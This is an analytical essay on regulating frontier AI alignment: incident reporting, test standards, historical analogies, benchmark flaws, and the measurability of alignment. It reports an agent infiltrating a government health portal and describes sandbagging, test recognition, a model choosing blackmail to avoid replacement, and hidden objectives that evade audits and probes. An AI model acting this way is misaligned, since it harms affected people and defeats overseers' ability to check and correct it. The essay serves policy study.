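Australia has proposed binding rules after an incident involving an AI agent. An OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. On November 10, 2026, the government published the recommendations of a review of the incident and announced that it would legislate requirements for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

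- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government calls the rules the "Australian AI Standards", but it has not published a draft or said what evaluators would examine. Nobody yet knows whether the law or the developer would set the pass mark.

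The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 mentions alignment more directly than the state laws do. But according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it leaves open who is qualified to assess the companies and what makes an assessor independent. She points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. Her company sells such assessments, so it could gain from stricter requirements.

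### Following the rules with a misaligned model

A developer can comply fully with its own framework and still deploy a misaligned model. In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and listed misalignment or loss of control among the main threats covered by only three: Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings cover misalignment. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company.

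Even a framework that covers loss of control can set a weak standard. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed deployment if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. SB 53 penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not those that a developer makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds, so a developer that wrongly but reasonably believed its model was safe could say so without breaking the law.

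Supporters can reply that misalignment matters to the law only if a model could do serious damage. If a weak model leaves its scope, the customer can stop using it or sue. This reply works for weak models, but Singer and colleagues note that frontier models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to show that its protections are sufficient. Checking customers' identities may stop criminals from using the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from attacking someone on its own initiative. For that risk, the developer has to show either that the model couldn't carry out the attack or that it wouldn't try, and the second is a claim about alignment.

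Capability tests also assume that the model is doing its best. If a model recognized a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer might place it in too low a tier. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model to do well on similar tasks before they test it. To use capability thresholds safely, regulators still have to ask whether a model is holding back on one kind of task. They may find this easier to answer than whether the model is aligned, because it is a narrower question.

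### Whether incident reports come early enough

Incident reports could offset some of these weaknesses if they arrived before serious harm occurred. But the three state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, and most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that entered a government website and hurt nobody might not meet any part of the definition. The Australian review recommended considering mandatory deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior, which could cover such cases.

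California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once a developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. All three require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A coding agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day would complete another 150,000 during California's 15 days. If a model misbehaves only when there are no signs of monitoring, the developer may not discover the incident for months, and the deadline doesn't start until then.

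Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that society will have time to learn from small failures because organizations will adopt AI gradually. Gradual adoption protects an organization that is deciding whether to use an agent, but it gives much less protection to a website owner, who doesn't choose which agents try to get in. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and don't claim that it is enough.

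Other industries show that regulators can act on incidents before anyone dies, if they have the power to stop a product. After the second Boeing 787 battery failure in January 2013, the FAA grounded American 787s within about a day, without needing to know why the batteries had failed. Airlines resumed flights only after Boeing had changed the battery system. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act. If California's officials received a similar warning, however, SB 53 would only let them pass on the report and, if the developer had broken the law, sue for a fine.

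## The view that standards written now would fix weak tests in place

An official who can only fine a developer may well want an alignment standard to enforce, and step 6 of the argument recommends writing one. Some people who agree that the standard is missing think it would be a mistake to write it yet, because it would have to rely on tests that researchers don't fully trust, and regulators and companies might keep using those tests long after better ones existed.

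In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be "ill-conceived and obstruct progress". He pointed out that for a danger such as AI helping somebody build a biological weapon, nobody had past incidents to study, statistics on how often they happen, or a rigorous AI safety program to copy.

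### How an early standard could do harm

Suppose a government adopts the 1,000 scripted tasks from earlier as its official test of whether a coding agent stays within its scope. Developers would train their agents on similar tasks and release whichever version scored best. Scores would rise, but even if no developer cheated, much of the gain might come from habits that only help on such tasks.

The test would also be hard to replace. Contracts, insurance policies and other countries' laws would refer to it, and a committee might need years to agree on a successor. The committee writing aviation's machine learning standard has needed years. If researchers found a better test the next year, a developer would get no legal benefit from using it.

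A certificate can also make people less careful. Suppose an uncertified agent leaves its scope once in 1,000 tasks, but its customers review its work and catch nine of every ten violations, so one violation gets through in every 10,000 tasks. The developer then improves the agent until it leaves its scope once in 2,000 tasks, and earns a certificate. If customers stop reviewing its work, one violation gets through in every 2,000 tasks, five times as many as before. Critics make a related complaint about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products.

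Compliance costs burden small companies most. A $2 million assessment would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earned $10 million. Large companies also have the staff to sit on the committees that write standards, where they could favor tests that suit their own products. An exemption for small developers, like the one in California's law, lowers their compliance costs but doesn't reduce large companies' influence on those committees.

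People who prefer a weak standard to none reply that developers already use weak tests and choose them privately. A public standard would at least let everyone see which tests they were, and an official could penalize a developer who skipped one. The committee could also fix problems in the standard that each dispute revealed. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, is the third revision of a document first published in 1982.

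### Passwords

The best-known official advice to age badly is the password guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fortune (2017) reported that Bill Burr, who worked at NIST, wrote it in 2003 as Appendix A of Special Publication 800-63. NIST published it in June 2004. Entrepreneur reported that Burr had little data and was under pressure to finish quickly.

Burr expressed how hard a password is to guess in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. He gave a freely chosen eight-character password 18 bits. If the system had a composition rule, which requires users to mix kinds of characters such as capitals and symbols, he added 6 bits, which implies 2⁶ = 64 times as many guesses. He had no large collection of real passwords to check this against, so he started from experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon in which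 people guessed the next letter of an English text.

Hackers later stole and leaked whole databases of passwords, and researchers could see which ones people had actually chosen. Users had met the rules with as little effort as possible. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the current edition, gives the example of a user who would have picked "password" and, under a composition rule, picks "Password1!" instead, which attackers are likely to try too.

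Organizations seem to have copied the parts of Burr's guidance that were easy to enforce and left out his warnings. He called his estimates a rough rule of thumb, and warned that requiring random-looking passwords would backfire because people would write them down. Fortune says the document told people to change passwords every 90 days, but the appendix in the 2006 edition doesn't mention 90 days, and its examples assume changes every two years or every ten. The habit of changing passwords regularly is older. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, cites a computer scientist who traced it to 1970s military mainframes that had no network connection.

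Some of the evidence against these policies existed before Burr started. In 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published research on how password policies were failing users. Sasse had begun the research at the request of accountants at BT, the British telephone company, where the cost of help desk support for password problems was tripling every year. A lack of evidence therefore explains only part of the delay in correcting the rules.

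NIST's revision of December 2011 still had an appendix on password strength, according to a mailing list post, *Password scheme design tool* (Morgan, 2011). NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, after 13 years, and said that organizations should not require periodic changes. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them, and then make small alterations such as increasing a number, which gives a "false sense of security". Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. NIST did not prohibit periodic changes and composition rules until its edition of July 2025, according to Netwrix's *NIST password guidelines*.

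Many websites were slower still. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) found that 45% of 120 popular sites still required particular kinds of characters, five years after NIST changed its advice. But *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023), which covered more than 20,000 sites, found that the most common policies imposed few requirements. The same team did find stricter composition rules on top-ranked sites.

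The best-documented drawback of the old password policies is the time they took. According to Bentham's Gaze, Sasse found that staff in many organizations could spend up to 30 minutes a day creating, entering and recovering passwords. That figure doesn't measure how many break-ins the rules caused or prevented.

### Steam boilers

The engineers who first wrote rules for steam boilers also knew much less than they would have liked, but their rules have a far better reputation. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed a national code in 1914 and published it in 1915. A. A. Griffith published his theory of how cracks spread in brittle materials in 1921, six years after the code, and engineers took decades more to extend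 the theory to steel.

ASME's engineers compensated for what they didn't know with a large margin. They limited the pressure in a cylindrical boiler to

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's, *R* the radius of the boiler and *F* a factor of safety, normally 5. For half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a radius of 30 inches and a joint 80% as strong as the plate, the limit is about 147 pounds per square inch. By the same formula, the boiler should not burst until about 733. The difference left room for cracks, corrosion and poor workmanship that nobody could calculate. An alignment committee could not copy this method, because there is no scale on which a model could be five times as aligned as it needs to be.

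Explosions in the United States became much rarer over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures, but it is harder to show that the code was responsible. ASME had no power to enforce it, and states and cities had such different rules that their chief inspectors founded a national board in 1919 to make the rules consistent. Better design and maintenance had already made explosions of locomotive boilers much less common by the end of the 19th century. Factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors. States adopted the code in different years, so comparing early and late adopters would provide better evidence than the national trend.

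Inspection under written rules didn't prevent every disaster. In the spring of 1910, a Massachusetts inspector allowed an ice company in Pittsfield to run its second-hand boiler at 70 pounds per square inch. That December, the boiler exploded because of a faulty pressure gauge, and 17 people died.

The boiler code probably helped, but the case for writing standards early depends more on how engineers could correct it. When a boiler explodes, everyone nearby knows, and an inspector can examine the pieces. ASME now publishes a new edition of the code every two years. Flaws in password rules were harder to find, because the owner of a password may never learn that an attacker guessed it. Until researchers had leaked passwords to study, they had little chance of tracing the problem to a composition rule.

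Some alignment failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's database, would be as obvious as an exploding boiler. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is much more like the password case, because people relying on the test would see nothing wrong. An early standard is therefore less risky if it covers failures that users are bound to notice.

### How long two coding benchmarks lasted

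AI tests have gone out of date much faster than rules about passwords or boilers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, gives a model a problem report from a real software project and runs hidden tests on its solution. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. Developers soon routinely reported scores on the benchmark when announcing new models.

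By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem report didn't mention, so a working solution could fail.

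The audit covered difficult problems, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved all but those 82 would have scored about 84%, barely above the leading score. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which meant the models had seen them in training.

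OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the previous September. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in Pro are broken. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those tasks may have had tests so loose that an incomplete solution passed. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

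OpenAI recommended Verified for about 18 months and Pro for about five. It could abandon each test within months of finding the flaws because no law required anyone to use it. Flawed tests also matter to people who would regulate capability instead of alignment, since officials who relied on one could put a model in the wrong risk tier.

These withdrawals are only partial evidence about alignment tests. People use capability benchmarks to rank models, so a benchmark loses its value once every model does well on it. A safety test can stay useful when everyone passes, as a load test for ladders does. Leaked coding problems give a model a higher score than it deserves, but a model that has seen an alignment test may also learn to recognize such tests and behave well only during them.

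The most important difference is that engineers could tell that a coding problem was flawed by reading a rejected solution and seeing that it worked, while nobody has an equally direct way to check an alignment score. A bad alignment test could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than 18 months.

### Standards that people expect to replace

Karnofsky doesn't want to wait for mature science, which he thinks could take decades. He wants companies to develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. His main examples are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. He describes these as a sort of "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that people can try. Google DeepMind called its first framework of this kind, in early 2024,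 exploratory. Karnofsky suggests that critics should look less at how rigorous these commitments are and more at how often companies revise them, and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list.

The number of revisions is a poor measure by itself, since a company can revise a commitment to make it easier to keep. An outsider would need to know what each revision changed and which evidence prompted it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon after the article appeared, also leaves most of the revising to companies and asks policymakers to encourage it.

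Singer and colleagues value California's law mainly for the evidence it collects. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. However, they also expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed a company's framework must be, to shape risk management for years. So even a law designed to collect evidence can entrench a mistake, because officials will mostly learn about what they thought to ask for.

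Another approach is to give a standard an expiry date. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but that is more than three times as long as OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Verified. A legislature could also require an immediate review after certain events. For an alignment standard, these might include a serious incident involving a certified model, or an audit that finds flaws in more than 5% of the test's tasks. If every new model passed at its first attempt, a review could establish whether the models had improved or developers had learned the test. These triggers work only if somebody is looking for the evidence, so a fixed date is useful in case nobody is.

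The legislature would also have to decide what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. Stopping approvals would harm developers because the committee was late, while continuing them without a test would give developers a reason to slow the committee down.

### How to tell that a standard has become harmful

A weak standard can be useless without being harmful. To check whether it has become useless, officials could have an outside evaluator test each newly certified model on tasks that no developer has seen. If scores on the official test keep rising while results on the unseen tasks stay flat, developers are probably optimizing for the official test, and a higher score no longer means a model is better aligned.

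To show that the standard is doing harm, officials would also need to know how customers respond to a certificate. They could follow a group of companies before and after their coding agents are certified. If more violations get through per 10,000 tasks afterwards because the companies have given the agents wider permissions or stopped reviewing their work, people would be safer without the certificate, even if the agents themselves had improved. Comparing companies that buy certified agents with companies that don't would be less reliable, because careful companies may be more likely to insist on a certificate. For the before-and-after comparison, companies would need to start reporting their violations, the number of tasks and the amount of human review before the standard took effect.

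## Whether alignment can be measured

An outside evaluator's unseen tasks can expose a weak alignment test only if they measure alignment better than the official test does. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, have worked out what is needed to decide which of two instruments to trust.

### What metrologists require

Metrologists take their terms from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). To weigh cheese on a shop scale, for example, the shopkeeper has to define the quantity, such as the mass of the cheese without its wrapper, and choose a unit. A technician then calibrates the scale by placing known weights on it and recording what it displays. A laboratory has compared those weights with more accurate ones, which another laboratory compared with a national standard. Metrologists call a documented chain of such comparisons traceability. The result also needs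 a stated uncertainty, such as 500 grams plus or minus 2 grams.

Under the metrologists' vocabulary, people can measure a property only if it has a magnitude, though a ranking is enough. Geologists rank minerals' hardness by which one scratches which, although the ranking doesn't show how much harder one is than another. Blood type has no magnitude, so doctors classify it rather than measure it. Software engineers use a looser definition. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, quotes an ISO/IEC standard under which assigning either a number or a category to something counts as measurement. An evaluator who labels a model "aligned" has therefore measured it by the software engineers' definition but not by the metrologists'.

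Risk ratings such as "very low" and "low" are meant to rank risks in order. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyzed the first version of Anthropic's AI safety levels, since replaced, as such a scale. The company inferred a model's level from evidence such as its capabilities and test results. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels tracked the risk and whether different evaluators would assign the same one. Her questions also apply to newer ratings, because a regulator can learn little about a model from a rating that depends on who assigns it.

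### How temperature became measurable

The history of the thermometer suggests that people may be able to measure alignment before everyone agrees what it is. In the early 1600s, experimenters had thermoscopes, in which trapped air moved a column of liquid as the air warmed or cooled. A thermoscope could show that a room had become warmer, but two people in different cities could not compare readings. By the middle of the 1700s, instrument makers were marking their thermometers at fixed points, usually melting ice and boiling water, and dividing the space between into equal degrees.

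Equal divisions on a thermometer are accurate only if the liquid expands evenly, and nobody could check that without already knowing the temperature. A thermometer filled with water and marked this way would read less than 30 degrees when the true temperature was 50°C.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people escaped this circle. In work published in 1772, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature the mixture should reach. Mercury came closer to the calculated values than the other liquids he tried, but the calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault dropped that assumption and tested only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures,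 while air thermometers agreed well. In 1848, after people had been using thermometers for two centuries, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance.

| Step | Temperature | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument that responds to the property | Thermoscopes | Tests and audits that catch some misaligned behavior |
| Fixed points for calibration | Melting ice and boiling water | None agreed, though researchers have begun building models with known faults |
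| Agreement between instruments | Regnault's air thermometers | Weak: OpenAI's tests favored GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, and a British test favored Sol |
| A definition independent of any instrument | Thomson's scale | None |

Researchers can improve their alignment tests before they agree on a definition of alignment. The lack of fixed points, meaning models that everyone accepts as aligned or as misaligned to a known degree, is a more serious problem. Without one, nobody can tell which of two conflicting tests is wrong. Alignment may also turn out to be several properties. An agent might always stay within its scope but mislead users about what it has done, and a single number would not describe that agent well.

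### A review of 445 benchmarks

Psychologists have long tested for properties that have no fixed points, such as personality. They judge these tests by their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Evidence for construct validity includes tasks that cover all the important parts of the property and scores that predict what happens outside the test. Scores should also agree with scores on other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and differ from scores on tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, a weak coding agent may stay within its scope only because it can't find a way out. If scores on a scope test followed agents' skill at breaking into computers, the test would be measuring capability rather than alignment.

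*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. The review started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded how the designers had defined the property, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

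About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. About 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) measured alignment, and their definitions were often contested because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" cover. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get.

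Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one coding agent stays within its scope in 96 of 100 tasks and another in 92. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time by chance, so a buyer who chose the first agent on this evidence might not be getting a better one.

The review's grading is itself uncertain, because two reviewers who independently graded a random sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also didn't examine companies' private evaluations. Still, the American government's AI testing center has reached a similar view. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements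 are valid".

### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

Even a perfectly valid test needs an enormous number of runs to support a claim about rare failures. The limit of about 3 in 1,000 for an agent with 1,000 clean runs is one case of a general rule. If the agent violates its scope with probability *p* in each task, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper limit is the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

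(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim that the agent leaves its scope at most once in a million tasks, the developer needs about three million tasks without a violation. At 10,000 tasks a day, the test would take 300 days, and the developer would probably have released a newer model by then. The same arithmetic applies to the miles self-driving cars must drive.

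The rule holds only if the tasks are independent and representative of the agent's real work. A developer who writes 50 tasks and makes 20 slight variations of each may have much closer to 50 independent trials than 1,000, and the limit would then be about 6% instead of 0.3%. If the model can recognize a test, the tasks are unrepresentative no matter how many the developer runs.

### When the model recognizes the test

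If an agent passes three million tests but recognizes every one as a test, the developer has shown only that it behaves well when it recognizes a test. If the agent thought it was unobserved in 1% of its real tasks and went outside its scope in a tenth of those, it would commit one violation per 1,000 customer tasks, a thousand times the supposed limit of one per million.

Evaluation awareness can grow without anyone training for it. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tracked how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so a falling rate might mean that it recognized fewer tests or that it wrote about them less.

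Apollo and OpenAI also found evidence that recognizing a test made models less likely to act covertly. They acknowledged that this effect might explain some of their best-known result, the large drop in scheming after special training.

Other experiments suggest that the effect can be large. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave models a fictional office job in which they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The model sorted the runs itself, so something else about them might explain part of the difference. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognizing tests, and misaligned behavior increased in some evaluations. This is better evidence of cause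 and effect, although suppressing such patterns may also disturb other parts of the model.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize, for example by building them from logs of real work. They then need to show that the model did not recognize the test, and the model's own reasoning is weak evidence of that.

### The same record from two different models

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test record, however long, can show whether a model has a hidden objective that it conceals during every evaluation. Such a model would produce the same record as one that never had the objective.

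In probability theory, evidence should not change our belief in a hypothesis if it is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. If a model is certain to pass every test whether or not it has a hidden objective, an official who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective should still think so after a million passes.

The argument is valid, but it assumes perfect concealment. If a deceptive model revealed itself in one test out of 1,000, its chance of getting through 3,000 tests undetected would be about 5%, and a clean record would reduce the official's suspicion from 10% to about 0.5%. Behavioral tests can therefore provide good evidence against imperfect concealment, but none against perfect concealment. Today's models often conceal misaligned behavior poorly, which is why ordinary testing has found so many examples of it. An official who wants to rely on a clean record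 has to judge how well a model of that capability could conceal an objective, and the answer may change with each new model.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias. They object to using these tests to show that something is absent, particularly a hidden objective or deception. Like Navaie, they reject the comparison with aviation's bounds on probability, and they add that physics limits what an aircraft can do.

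### Grading 21 rules for an "audit gap"

Seth and Sankarapu graded 21 laws, codes and other governance documents on a five-level scale of access to find out how far governments rely on such tests. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only ask the model questions. Higher levels add documents, then partial access to the model's internals, then its full weights and training data, and finally the privileged access of a state. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access required for the evidence a document accepts and the access independent evaluators can normally get.

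They rated a document green if evaluators could already check the claims, amber if special access arrangements could make checking possible, and red if checking would require access that evaluators don't have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 documents were amber. Singapore's guidance, with its AI Verify testing tools, was rated part green and part amber, because ordinary tests can measure most of what it calls for. A United Nations resolution received no color. The paper's text mentions four reds, but its full table has three: one set of articles in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and the stricter Californian bill that the governor had vetoed.

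These grades depend heavily on judgment. Seth and Sankarapu say that deciding what access an evaluator should normally have is partly a normative choice, and that they checked only four rows against the original legal texts. SB 53 was one of the four, but they describe it as having no civil penalties when the state can sue for them. They also assign the same level of access to SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, but rate one red and the other amber.

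SB 53 is graded on whether anyone can verify the absence of hidden objectives, which the law does not require developers to prove. The grades are therefore weak evidence that governments demand the impossible. They are better evidence that a developer can satisfy most of these rules without giving an outsider any way to check for a hidden objective.

### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence from interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. They work at Lexsi Labs, which does interpretability research, so they have a stake in this proposal. They concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone.

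The best-known evidence that auditing can help comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. For instance, the model believed the graders liked chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

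Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included interpretability, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and searching the data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. This shows the value of access, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. Luck may also have played a part, since only one team had such limited access.

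A larger experiment in 2026 was less favorable to interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and trained them not to confess. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it found the behavior. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning the models in varied ways, without looking inside. Some tools that worked well when tested alone didn't help the investigator at all. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior, so results from artificial faults may not carry over to faults that arise on their own.

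Another method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Apollo researchers in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with so few false alarms, if a coding agent were deceptive in one of its 10,000 daily tasks, the probe would flag about 100 honest responses for every deceptive one. The Apollo researchers judged the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defense.

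Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial of such evidence. A developer would claim that its model reliably does some specific thing, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, and support the claim in three ways:

- a linear probe that detects the relevant requests
- an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to cause the refusals, to see whether they stop
- a comparison showing that this internal structure appeared during safety training

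An independent evaluator would repeat the work inside secure hardware to keep the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. The proposal is one of the few that attempt to state an acceptance criterion, because it includes minimum scores. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 at telling relevant cases from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That figure comes from what the Apollo probes had achieved, not from an estimate of how many errors society could tolerate.

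The trial also isn't ready for the models that worry regulators most. Seth and Sankarapu think that parts of it are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that secure hardware can't yet handle the full procedure on models with more than 405 billion. Evaluators would need the developer's permission whatever the model's size. A developer that knew the test could also train a model to have internal patterns that passed the probe but didn't control the model's behavior.

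### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

Britain has given some of this work to its national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's standards for units such as the kilogram. NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026 and launched it in November. In its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years and asks for a focus on "highly capable AI systems".

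According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the Centre will work on the science behind AI testing, help companies try out new assurance methods, and coordinate the people doing such work. It plans to develop ways to define what a test measures, state the uncertainty, and make results repeatable and comparable. Metrologists require these things of any instrument, and many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not fully meet these requirements.

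The launch page mentions measuring AI "performance and behaviour" but not alignment. NPL spent part of the autumn asking outsiders which testing problems it should take on first. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) explains that NPL's questions focused on methods, tools and infrastructure, while recognizing that regulation also matters. The Centre may also move away from testing models on their own. Hoffmann, who now heads the Centre, listed a shift "from measuring models to measuring real world impacts" among five principles for assurance in *Getting the Measure of AI* in March. Measuring impacts would reveal many failures that tests miss, but only after release, which is too late for an official deciding whether to allow the release.

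Other countries are working on comparability too. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July. If several institutes followed the same procedure on the same model, they could check whether their alignment tests give consistent results, as Regnault did with thermometers.

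### What would count as a usable measure

A regulator doesn't need a number for alignment as a whole. For the coding agent, a usable measure might be how often, per 10,000 tasks, it uses an account, file or network address outside an agreed list. The agent would do these tasks in a customer's own systems, with no sign that it is being watched. This measure has a defined quantity and a unit. It leaves out deception and much else, so a developer could use it to support a claim that the agent stays within its permitted scope, but not a claim that the agent is aligned.

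Evaluators would then have to calibrate the test, which they could do using models with planted faults. Suppose an outside team builds 20 agents that leave their scope only when they think nobody is watching, mixes them with sound ones, and asks the evaluator to pick them out. If the evaluator finds all 20 and flags no sound agent, we can be 95% confident that the method catches at least 86% of such agents. An official who thought a new agent had a 10% chance of having this fault could then lower that estimate to about 1.5% after a clean result. To show with the same confidence that the method catches at least 99%, the evaluator would need to find all of about 300 planted agents. These figures assume that real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, so the team building the agents should try hard to make them difficult to detect.

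The stated uncertainty would have to include the chance that the agent recognized the test, as well as the 3/*n* that comes from running only *n* trials. A second laboratory should get a similar result using its own tasks. The scores should also predict how agents behave after release. Officials could record the scores of ten agents before release and count each agent's violations over the following six months. If the agents with the best scores committed as many violations as the rest, the test would not be fit for approving an eleventh agent.

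## Whether safety can be judged before a standard of proof is agreed: autonomous vehicles

Officials allowed self-driving cars onto public roads before experts had agreed how to prove them safe, so they now have years of records from after the cars' release. The cars are similar to AI models in that much of their software learns from data, so engineers can't tell from the code how a car will behave at an unfamiliar intersection. In 2018, California first let Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, test cars with nobody at the wheel. The state has since widened some permissions and withdrawn others, while experts still disagree about what would count as proof of safety.

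### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The limit that applies to a coding agent's clean runs also applies to miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report that the research institute RAND published in 2016, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need

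*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

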